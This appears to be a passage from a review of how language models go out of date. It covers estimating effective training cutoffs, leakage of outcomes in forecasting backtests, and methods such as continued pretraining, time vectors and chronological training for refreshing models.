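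For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes, that month was March 2020, which is also the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama, whose training data includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, it was in mid-2019.

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for passages resembling the articles and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions from before 2023. Even a new web crawl collects years-old copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites never updated. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so the training data can contain one current version of an article and many old ones.

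Two comparisons support this explanation. The Pile's makers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. The developers of FalconRW left out Wikipedia's own site, but their model still best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

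An effective cutoff mostly reflects which version of a text was most common in the training data, not where the model's knowledge ends. A model that best predicts the 2019 wording of an article may still have learned the result of a 2022 election from news reports. On *New York Times* articles, the perplexity of the Pile models began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends. The stated cutoff date was therefore a better guide for news than for an encyclopedia that people keep rewriting.

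### Dating a model by the questions it can answer

Questions about dated events also work for commercial models, whose perplexity is usually unavailable. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They kept 1,713, or about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. The model that drafted the questions also scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answers.

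They then ordered each model's scores by date and used PELT, a standard changepoint algorithm, to look for sudden drops. PELT divides the series into stretches, each with its own average, and adds a break only if the improvement in fit exceeds a fixed penalty. Nobody has to specify the number of breaks in advance.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Breaks in the scores | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
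|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | November 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | December 2023 |
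| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

For the first three models, the last break is within two months of the developer's stated cutoff. For GPT-OSS-120B it comes ten months before the cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends at the break. However, the two Gemma models have the same stated cutoff, and their last breaks are four months apart. The break marks the point at which a model can no longer answer many questions. A smaller model retains less from each month of news, so it may reach that point well before its training data ends.

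Pęzik and colleagues suggest that earlier breaks, like the one in February 2023 for Claude Sonnet 4, may correspond to separate phases of training. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because at least eleven models from nine companies have a break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and the companies probably didn't all end a phase of training then. Harder questions from that month on, or less web text about later events, could affect many models at once. Grok-4 and GPT-4o have no break there, so any change in the questions was not large enough to cause a break in every model.

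A model's score can also fall because it refuses to answer more often. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. At the first break, Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, while its refusals rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If refusals scored zero, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 both before and after the break, so it answered fewer questions about later events but answered them just as well.

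### Dating a model by its verb tenses

A text written in 2023 usually refers to 2019 in the past tense and to 2026 in the present or future. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to estimate training cutoffs. They gave models the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future verbs are more probable than the past ones.

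For 13 base models (models without later fine-tuning), the estimated year differed from the stated cutoff year by 0.85 years on average, or about 10 months. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this older method, which estimates the age of a model's Wikipedia text rather than the end of all its training data.

The measure is also coarser than the average suggests, because the probe gives only whole years. Four models were exactly right, seven were off by one year and two by two years. Eight of the nine wrong estimates were too early. A version of the prompt that includes the month had an average error of 9 months, but more than half of the total error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose estimate was January 2029. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but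 a researcher who does not know the true cutoff cannot always tell which estimate is the outlier.

The same experiments help to explain why a model's answer about the current year is a poor guide to when its pretraining text ends. In OLMo2-1B, that answer came largely from fine-tuning. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, the model gave the current year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

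### Skill, recency and leakage

A decline in scores after the cutoff, such as the steeper one that Dai and colleagues reported for Daily Oracle, can have more than one cause, even when the cutoff is known exactly. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies *backtests*, in which researchers ask a model to forecast an event as if from an earlier date, although the outcome is already known. Zhang and Stadie divide a model's score into three components.

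Suppose a model's training data ends in July, and researchers ask it to forecast, as if in May, whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June. *Skill* is its ability to reason about such decisions. *Recency* is its legitimate advantage on matters close to its cutoff, such as detailed knowledge of that spring's inflation figures. *Leakage* is knowledge of the outcome from June reports in the training data. For a decision in August, the model may still benefit from recency but not from leakage. Knowing the June decision would be appropriate in a test of recall, but in a forecasting test it makes the model look better than it will be on events that have not happened yet.

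A common check for leakage compares scores before and after the cutoff, or on older and newer questions. Zhang and Stadie tried it on yes/no questions that could not have leaked, taken from ForecastBench, which collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They measured the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A forecast of 70% for an event that happens has a loss of 0.09. Each model's score was the crowd's loss minus the model's loss, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd.

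For each of five leading models, the researchers kept only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all scored significantly higher on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The difference for MiniMax-M3 was only 0.017, which was not significant. The usual check would therefore have flagged four of the five models for leakage, which was impossible if their stated cutoffs are right.

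Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency. To support this, they compared all five models on the same questions, from March 2026 onwards, and the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, none of them significant. They argue that a longer test period contains a larger contrast in recency. But a longer period also leaves more time for the questions or the crowd's accuracy to change, which would affect all the models alike. The experiment is good evidence that scores can fall after the cutoff without leakage, but weaker evidence that recency is the cause.

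### Why scores alone cannot separate them

Suppose a model's average Brier loss is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on questions from after it. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Loss before the cutoff if nothing had leaked | Effect of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.12 | 0 |
| Some of each | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Leakage only | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The middle column is the loss the model would have had with legitimate knowledge alone. Nobody can observe this loss, because the model has already trained on the outcomes. More test questions would make the estimates of 0.12 and 0.18 more precise, but would not help to choose between the rows.

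In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, g is the date of a question's outcome minus the date of the cutoff, so it is negative for questions that could have leaked. The observed loss m(g) is the honest loss m₀(g) minus the effect of leakage L(g):

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g), where L(g) ≥ 0 before the cutoff and L(g) = 0 after it

The quantity of interest is B, the average of L(g) over questions from before the cutoff. There, the data determine only m(g). Any honest loss between m(g) and 1, the largest possible Brier loss, is consistent with them, so:

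0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average of m(g) before the cutoff)

Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this range is possible. In the example, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The upper end is unrealistic, because a program that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.25. If the model's honest loss was no worse than that, B could still be anything up to 0.13, and all three rows of the table remain possible.

Conversely, a model may have the same loss before and after the cutoff despite leakage, since the earlier questions may have been harder and leaked outcomes may have offset the extra difficulty.

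### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One remedy uses the exact date of the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas a model cannot have memorised any outcome from after its training data ends. Leakage should therefore produce a sudden jump in the loss. The two invented models below both have average losses of 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.18 after it:

| Month relative to cutoff | 3rd before | 2nd before | Last before | 1st after | 2nd after | 3rd after |
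|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without leakage | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Model with leakage | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The first model's loss rises by 0.02 every month, and lines drawn through the months before and after the cutoff meet there at 0.15. For the second model, the line through the earlier months reaches 0.135 at the cutoff, and the line through the later months starts at 0.165. Leakage causes this jump of 0.03, and the rest of the difference between the averages comes from gradual change.

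Zhang and Stadie tested this remedy by deliberately introducing leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about forecasting questions. The reports were the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's included the outcomes. The second copy therefore gained recency without leakage. At the date they chose as the cutoff, the first copy showed a jump of 0.052. The second showed a jump of only 0.012, which could be chance.

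Small leaks had a noticeable effect. A single report of an outcome lowered the loss on that question by about 0.01 on average, and 64 copies lowered it by 0.063. This is partly because the Brier loss squares the error. A model that gives 30% to an event that happened has a loss of 0.49. If leaked information moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the loss falls by three quarters, to about 0.12.

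The true average benefit on the questions with planted reports was 0.024, and the jump was about twice that. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy became more likely to answer "no" to every question, which worsened its scores on questions from after the cutoff. A jump therefore measures the total effect of leaked text on scores at the cutoff, including the damage to later forecasts.

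With real models, a jump can also be too small. Training data contains few reports about the last weeks before a cutoff, because web crawlers need time to collect them. Some outcomes are practically certain before they are official, such as an election when the polls leave no doubt. And if the stated cutoff is wrong by ten months, a researcher will look for the jump at the wrong date.

### Comparing with a model that has not trained on the outcomes

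The other remedy uses a second model to estimate how much the first would have changed without leakage. The control models described earlier trained on text from the test period, but here the control must have no knowledge of the outcomes. Suppose the losses are:

| | Before the first model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

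The control has memorised nothing, but its loss still rises by 0.03, so leakage accounts for the other 0.03 of the tested model's 0.06 rise. Without leakage, the tested model's loss before its cutoff would be 0.15. The control can have a higher loss overall, as it does here, because the correction uses only the change in each model's loss. But the correction works only if recency and changes in the questions affect both models equally.

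That condition is hard to meet. A weak control might have a loss of 0.24 in both periods because it has learned too little to benefit from recency. The calculation would then attribute the full 0.06 to leakage. Models trained only on decades-old text are free of leaked outcomes but would fail as controls for this reason. A suitable control needs a training cutoff that is before the outcomes but recent enough for it to resemble the model under test.

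Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the control for five other models, on questions from before and after July 2025. The five scored between 0.006 and 0.060 better on the earlier questions without the control, but none showed significant leakage once it was applied. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for their main model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significant.

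These results do not rule out leakage in the five models. The tests could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more. Qwen's documented cutoff is given only as "2026", so its training data probably covers questions from before and after July 2025, and equal leakage in both periods would cancel out. Two of the corrected estimates were significantly negative, which suggests GPT-5 was not a perfect match.

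The clearest evidence of leakage in forecasting was for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest forecasts with those of two earlier GPT-5 models, which were made before the outcomes were known and so cannot contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025. But only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and similar comparisons at dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. The drop is probably not due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

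On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, GPT-4o showed a jump of 9 percentage points at its training cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a jump of 9.5 points at its own. Neither showed a significant jump at the other dates tested. Results for newer models were less clear. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, the opposite of what leakage would produce, because the control models improved more than GPT-5 did on later problems.

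### Why the problem is worst near the cutoff

Leakage can have its full effect on questions from just before the cutoff, but age has little effect in the first few months after it. Suppose leakage lowers a model's loss before the cutoff by 0.03, and age raises the loss by 0.002 a month after it. Three months after the cutoff, the loss has risen by 0.036, and age accounts for a sixth of the rise. Four years after the cutoff, the loss has risen by 0.126, and age accounts for about three quarters of the rise.

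Errors in the cutoff matter less over long gaps for the same reason. If a model's data really ends ten months before the stated date, a supposed gap of three months is actually thirteen months, while a supposed gap of five years is actually five years and ten months. In most of the long studies, the researchers also trained or fine-tuned the models themselves, so they could choose where the data ended.

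Researchers with several years of later material can also leave out questions from before the cutoff and compare, for example, the first year after it with the fifth. If the cutoff is roughly right, leaked outcomes cannot raise either score, but researchers still need a control model to account for changes in the questions. Talkie was trained on text from before 1931, but some information about the Second World War slipped into its training data. This leak makes its results for the 1940s hard to interpret, but it can distort a comparison between the 1960s and the 1990s much less.

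## How much of the loss does newer text recover?

The obvious remedy for an outdated model is to train it further on recent text, especially as making the model larger does not reliably slow its decline. This *continued pretraining* clearly improves text prediction. In the Twitter experiments of Loureiro and colleagues, each of seven quarterly updates improved the model's predictions of the newest tweets. Results on labelled tasks are less encouraging, as two studies from 2021 found that giving models newer unlabelled text before fine-tuning did little for classification.

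### Learning from each article as it arrives

The DeepMind researchers who trained the time-stratified model in 2021 also tested whether it could catch up during the test itself. They used *dynamic evaluation*, in which the model predicts a document, receives its score, and then trains briefly on that document before moving on to the next. If θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for its loss on the document and α for a small step size:

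new θ = θ − α × (gradient of ℓ)

The gradient gives the direction of weight changes that raises the loss, so moving the weights a small step the other way makes similar documents easier to predict. The model went through the 2018 and 2019 test documents in date order and predicted each one before training on it, so the test remained fair.

| Perplexity | WMT news | CustomNews | Scientific abstracts |
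|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stratified model | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| The same model with dynamic evaluation | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |
| Control model | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |
| Share of the difference recovered | 21% | 21% | 124% |

On news, dynamic evaluation closed about a fifth of the gap between the outdated model and the control model. That is a lot for 24,000 articles, since the CustomNews control model had trained on many gigabytes of text from the same two years. Even with dynamic evaluation, the outdated model fell further behind over time on both news collections, though more slowly.

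On scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the control model after about one week's worth of documents. A week of abstracts can hardly cover everything that changed in science, so part of this gain probably has little to do with how recent the text was. Both models had trained on less than a gigabyte of abstracts, and more training on abstracts from any year might have helped. Applying dynamic evaluation to the control model as well would have separated the effect of newer text from the effect of more training.

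The benefit was much larger for emerging new words such as "Novichok". Their perplexity fell from 109.73 to 66.26, a 40% drop, compared with 1.2% for all words. These words make up less than 1% of the WMT test text but account for roughly a quarter of the overall improvement. Even for a word's first mention in a document, perplexity fell from 695 to 357, because the model had processed earlier articles containing the word.

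The updates also caused forgetting. The updated model did worse than the original on text from 2007 to 2017, and the gap grew as the text got older. Updating only the bias terms, about 198,000 of the model's 287 million weights, worked almost as well as updating all of them.

### Why labelled tasks gain less

*Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) used three years of Reddit comments to test both ways of updating a model. Continued pretraining on comments from the same period as the test comments made BERT better at predicting hidden words in them. Fine-tuning on labelled comments from that period made it better at classifying them. But once BERT had adapted to Reddit in general, adapting it to the period as well through pretraining did not improve classification. BERT had learned changes in language that followed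 from events, but not the changes that mattered for classification.

Luu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the eight tasks described earlier. Continued pretraining on unlabelled text from the test period sometimes helped, but much less than fine-tuning on labelled data from that period.

For example, their party classifier can learn the names of new senators and the topics of the day from unlabelled 2020 tweets, but not which party each tweet's author belongs to. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on labels from 2015, it still learns that criticism of the president suggests a Republican author, a rule that was out of date by 2020.

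*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* reports an experiment that fits this explanation. It took a party classifier fine-tuned on 2015 tweets and replaced some of its weights with those of a classifier fine-tuned on 2020 tweets. Replacing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word on input, left its F1 on 2020 tweets at 59.0. Replacing everything except the embeddings raised it to 79.9, close to the 2020 classifier's 80.0. This suggests that most of the loss comes from how the classifier combines words. It does not prove that word meanings are unimportant, because fine-tuning may change most embeddings very little.

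### Adding and subtracting years

The same study proposes a cheaper way to update a model, using *time vectors*. A time vector is the change that fine-tuning on one period makes to a model's weights:

time vector for year t = weights after fine-tuning on year t − pretrained weights

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.56 after fine-tuning on 2012 and 0.52 after fine-tuning on 2016. The entries for that weight are the changes from its pretrained value, 0.06 and 0.02. Adding their average, 0.04, to the pretrained weight gives 0.54. Doing this for every weight produces a new model without any further training.

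Vectors from neighbouring years point in more similar directions than vectors from distant years, and the similarity tracks how well a model fine-tuned on one year does on the other. The researchers therefore tested whether averaging the vectors of the first and last years would help with the years in between. These are the results for the largest T5 model:

| Model | News, perplexity | News summaries, ROUGE-L | Party of a tweet's author, F1 |
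|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | 13.92 | 38.6 | 68.9 |
| Last year only | 13.84 | 35.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of the two vectors | 13.77 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.1 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year | 13.65 | 42.4 | 83.4 |

Compared with the better of the two single-year models, the plain average recovered 58% of the loss for party, 37% for news and 8% for summaries. The "best mixture" figures overstate what to expect in practice, because the researchers chose the proportions by their results on the test years. The average also draws on twice as much fine-tuning data as either single-year model. Averaging two models from the same year would have shown how much of the gain comes from the extra data.

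Filling in missing years is useful for archives, but a model in use needs to handle years that come after its labels. For this, the researchers combined three vectors. To update a party classifier from 2015 to 2020, they started with its own vector, added a vector from unlabelled 2020 tweets and subtracted one from unlabelled 2015 tweets:

estimated 2020 classifier = pretrained weights + a × (party, 2015) + b × (tweets, 2020) − c × (tweets, 2015)

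The difference between the two sets of unlabelled tweets is meant to represent what changed between the years. Using it with the larger models generally improved party classification and news summaries, and the gains grew as the gap between years widened. But the smallest model did not improve at party classification, and the middle-sized one did worse than the original classifier for 2016 and 2017 but better for 2019 and 2020.

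These gains are weak evidence that newer unlabelled text can replace newer labels. The researchers tried about 324 combinations of a, b and c for each test year and reported the best one, which a developer could not identify without labels from that year. Changing only a, which uses no newer text, also improved scores on many tasks, so some of the benefit must come from strengthening or weakening the effect of the original fine-tuning.

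Averaging the vectors of all years also failed to produce a model that works well in every year. For the smallest T5 model, the averaged version had a perplexity of 34.70 on news, slightly worse than the best single-year model (34.45) and far worse than a model fine-tuned on all the years together (29.17).

### Monthly updates over eleven years

Continued pretraining becomes harder when a developer has to repeat it for years, because each update can erase some of what the model learned before. TiC-LM, Li and colleagues' benchmark, tests this by training a model on its 114 web crawls in chronological order and measuring how well the model predicts both new and old pages.

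The best approach on general web pages combined *replay*, which mixes a fixed share of older text into each update, with a schedule that made the largest changes to the weights smaller from one update to the next. This brought the loss close to that of models retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation.

Replaying old text was essential for preventing forgetting on general web pages, but less so on narrower collections such as Wikipedia and software manuals. This makes sense if users of a manual mostly need the current version. Developers therefore have to decide how much older information matters for their use before choosing how much old text to replay.

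### Updating six finished models

TiC-LM starts with models that the researchers trained themselves. Most developers start with a finished model whose training data they cannot inspect. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* covers this case with six open models from three families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion weights. Five have a cutoff of December 2023, and the sixth, Gemma 3 1B, has one of August 2024.

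The researchers continued pretraining each model on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality educational web pages, all from crawls after its cutoff. The newest crawl dated from June 2025. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle questions from before and after the cutoff. They also wrote a new set of questions about events that happened after the last crawl, so that no page in the training text could report them. The table gives the changes in F1, in points:

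| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Questions from before the cutoff | Questions from after the cutoff | Events after the last crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 555 | +6 | +9 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | 0 | +2 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +4 | +7 | +2.8 |
| OLMo2 1B | 2,740 | +5 | +5 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +2 | +4 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −1 | −1 | +2.3 |
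| Average | | +2.7 | +4.3 | +2.8 |

Before continued pretraining, the models averaged about 52 on the earlier questions and 49 on the later ones. Afterwards they averaged about 55 and 53. Continued pretraining therefore closed about half of the gap between the two periods, though part of that gap may exist because the later questions are harder.

The average gain of 4.3 points overstates how much the models learned about recent events. They also gained 2.7 points on questions from before the cutoff and 2.8 on questions about events that happened after the new text was written. Only about 1.6 points are specific to the period that the new text covers, and repeating the training changed some scores by up to 1.5 points. The researchers interpret the gain on later events as better knowledge and reasoning about the present, but the models could also have become better at answering this type of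 question in general.

The true/false scores support the second interpretation. On questions from after its cutoff, Gemma's F1 rose from 49 to 60, while its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Unlike accuracy, this F1 penalises a model that gives one answer too often, so much of Gemma's F1 gain must come from dividing its answers more evenly between true and false.

A smaller experiment points the same way. The researchers updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each with six months of text, and tested it after every round:

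| Questions from | Original model | After text from the first half of 2024 | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| First half of 2024 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Second half of 2024 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| First half of 2025 | 50.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 |

On questions from 2025, the model gained 8.2 points, but 5.9 of them came from text written in the first half of 2024. That text helped more with questions about 2025 than with questions about its own period. Recent background may make later events easier to predict, but that doesn't obviously explain why the text helped less with the events it describes. The remaining 2.3 points are therefore a better estimate of what newer text added.

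The experiment's results on forgetting are more encouraging. After three rounds of updates, the score on questions from 2020 to 2023 was almost the same as at the start, and the final scores were close to those from a single update with all the text.

### Old pages in new crawls

The researchers attribute the lack of overall forgetting to the way web crawls work. Only about 30–40% of the addresses in the crawls they used were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, though the content of some may have changed since. Training on a new crawl therefore replays a lot of old material without anyone planning it.

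This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly, which would require removing the revisited pages and checking whether forgetting increased. The researchers argue that developers would not want to remove these pages, because they rarely know what a finished model trained on and earlier work on the same web collection found that removing duplicates across crawls lowered the quality of the text.

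General abilities changed little, and every model's average across 13 standard tests stayed within 1 point of its original score. Scores on the science questions in ARC-Challenge rose slightly for the group as a whole, but the two OLMo2 models lost about 6 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The OLMo2 models were also among those that gained most on the news questions.

Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. On true/false questions from before the cutoff, OLMo2 7B corrected 26.0% of its answers, but another 9.3% went from right to wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 8.2% and got 8.5% newly wrong, so its score hardly moved even though one answer in six had changed. Across the six models, between 8.5% and 13.1% of answers to these questions went from right to wrong.

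Chance probably explains some of this apparent forgetting, because any change to a model's weights can turn a lucky guess on a true/false question into a wrong answer. Across 191 combinations of models and training settings, those that corrected more answers also lost more, with about 0.6 lost for each additional one gained. The researchers see this as a trade-off between learning and remembering, but guesses changing by chance would produce a similar pattern.

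On multiple-choice questions, where a guess succeeds less often than on true/false ones, the models gained an average of 4.1 points on questions from after the cutoff and 0.5 on earlier ones. On true/false questions, they gained slightly less after the cutoff (4.6) than before it (5.4). The benefit specific to recent events therefore appears mainly in the multiple-choice results. These gains are approximate because they do not fully match the accuracies listed elsewhere in the paper. For OLMo2 7B on earlier true/false questions, the mismatch is almost 10 points.

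The main results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried two to nine learning rates for each model and reported the best result. They did not do this for three Qwen3 models, whose F1 rose by 3.9 points on later questions and 1.6 on earlier ones. But Qwen's developer does not publish a cutoff, so the dividing date of December 2023 is a guess.

Training on 40 billion tokens selected with a lower quality threshold brought little or no benefit over training on the 6 billion high-quality tokens. In the two models examined, scores stopped improving within the first third of training. The researchers suspect that models with more original training per weight have less room to learn. The table is compatible with this, but Llama 3.1 8B does not fit the pattern, and the correlation across the six models is not statistically significant.

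### Training in order of date

A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose the order of the training text as well as which text to include. Developers usually shuffle text from all years together. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, compared this with training in chronological order.

Researchers trained two models with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, saving a copy after each year, and the other on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. To test the models, the researchers built KairosQA, a set of 7,167 questions about facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. In the main test, a model chooses among four answers. The wrong answers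 come largely from neighbouring years, so the model has to associate each answer with the right date.

The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on facts from 2024, although its training text included that year. Each copy of the chronological model did best on the year just before its own training ended. Both models finished with about the same score on general language tests, although the chronological model lagged for much of its training.

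A likely reason is that older facts are repeated across more crawls. Pages about a coach appointed in 2020 can appear in every year's crawl from 2020 to 2024, while pages about one appointed in 2024 appear only in that year's. Shuffling therefore gives the older fact more weight throughout training, whereas in chronological order the model trains on the newest text last. Unlike the other losses described so far, this loss on recent facts affects events from before the cutoff.

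The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the final chronological model, unlike the shuffled one, had trained on a year of text from 2025, much of which would also mention the facts of 2024. But the copy saved after training on the 2024 text had no such advantage and still did best on 2023, so the order of training probably matters. Other open models, including some with more than twice as many weights, also declined on recent facts, and all were presumably trained on shuffled text.

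The cost is a relative loss of older knowledge. Fabre and colleagues tried to recover it by averaging the weights of the yearly copies, much as the time-vector study did. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final chronological model | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Equal average of all yearly copies | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
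| Average that doubles the weight each year | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 29.6 |

Both averages did worse than the final model in every year, including the oldest. Replay did little better. When half of the text in the last phase of training came from 2020, accuracy on older facts rose slightly, but accuracy on facts from 2021–2025 fell.

Replay worked much better in TiC-LM, probably because the two studies measure different things. TiC-LM mainly measures average loss on web pages, where most words do not depend on the year. KairosQA contains only questions whose answers changed, so training on the old answer again can interfere with the new one. Chronological training makes recent facts easier to retrieve, but retrieval is still far from reliable. The final model's best score is 38.6%, only about 14 points above chance.

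### How many years of text to use

Chronological training keeps the old text and changes only when the model sees it. Thomas and colleagues tested whether a developer should leave out the oldest text. At each of several cutoffs, they pretrained models on either all earlier web text or only the last five years of it, using five training settings. They then measured perplexity on text from the following year.

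The models trained on text from the last five years usually did better on web pages and on medical abstracts from the PubMed database. On scientific papers from arXiv, neither choice had a clear advantage. This fits the earlier finding that models sometimes predict new scientific papers at least as well as old ones. The researchers suggest sampling old text less often as it ages, rather than discarding it.

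They also continued pretraining these models on sets of 1.6 million tokens, each from a single year. In both scientific collections, text from the current year worked better than text from five years earlier at every cutoff. The newest year was always best for medical abstracts, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv papers.

Developers can test whether five years or the full history would work better for their own material, provided the test is recent. The latest year's results correctly predicted the better choice in 97% of cases. On web pages, five-year-old results did so in only 51% of cases, no better than chance.

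### Which kinds of loss can a developer repair?

The methods repair different things, and the studies tested them over very different gaps:

| What is out of date | Method | Period tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of news articles | dynamic evaluation | up to 2 years after training | about a fifth of the loss recovered |
| Recall of the past year's news (StreamingQA) | monthly continued pretraining | up to 1 year | about four fifths recovered |
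| Answers to Daily Oracle questions | continued pretraining on new crawls | up to 18 months | about half of the difference between periods closed |
| Prediction of web pages | monthly updates with replay | 11 years of crawls | close to retraining from scratch |
| Facts that change from year to year | training in order of date | 2018–2025 | better on recent years, relatively worse on older ones |
| Classification with old labels | newer unlabelled text | several years | small gains or none |

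The percentages are not directly comparable because each study defines full recovery differently. StreamingQA probably reports a high recovery because its models were updated on news from the same months as its questions. The Daily Oracle study used educational web pages, and only about 1% of the questions came from articles in its training text. For facts, the subject of the new text may therefore matter as much as its date.

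For classification, newer labelled data recovers the loss more dependably than newer unlabelled text, both in Luu and colleagues' tasks and in the software-vulnerability test. Over gaps of weeks or months, newer unlabelled text may make no measurable difference, as on the Twitter tasks of Ushio and Camacho-Collados.

A developer who needs only particular new facts can also put them in the prompt. This worked well in StreamingQA, but providing recent articles did not stop the decline on Daily Oracle's forecasting questions. Continued pretraining is more useful when the changes are spread across many words and topics, as they are after several years. Its cost depends largely on how much older knowledge the model has to keep.
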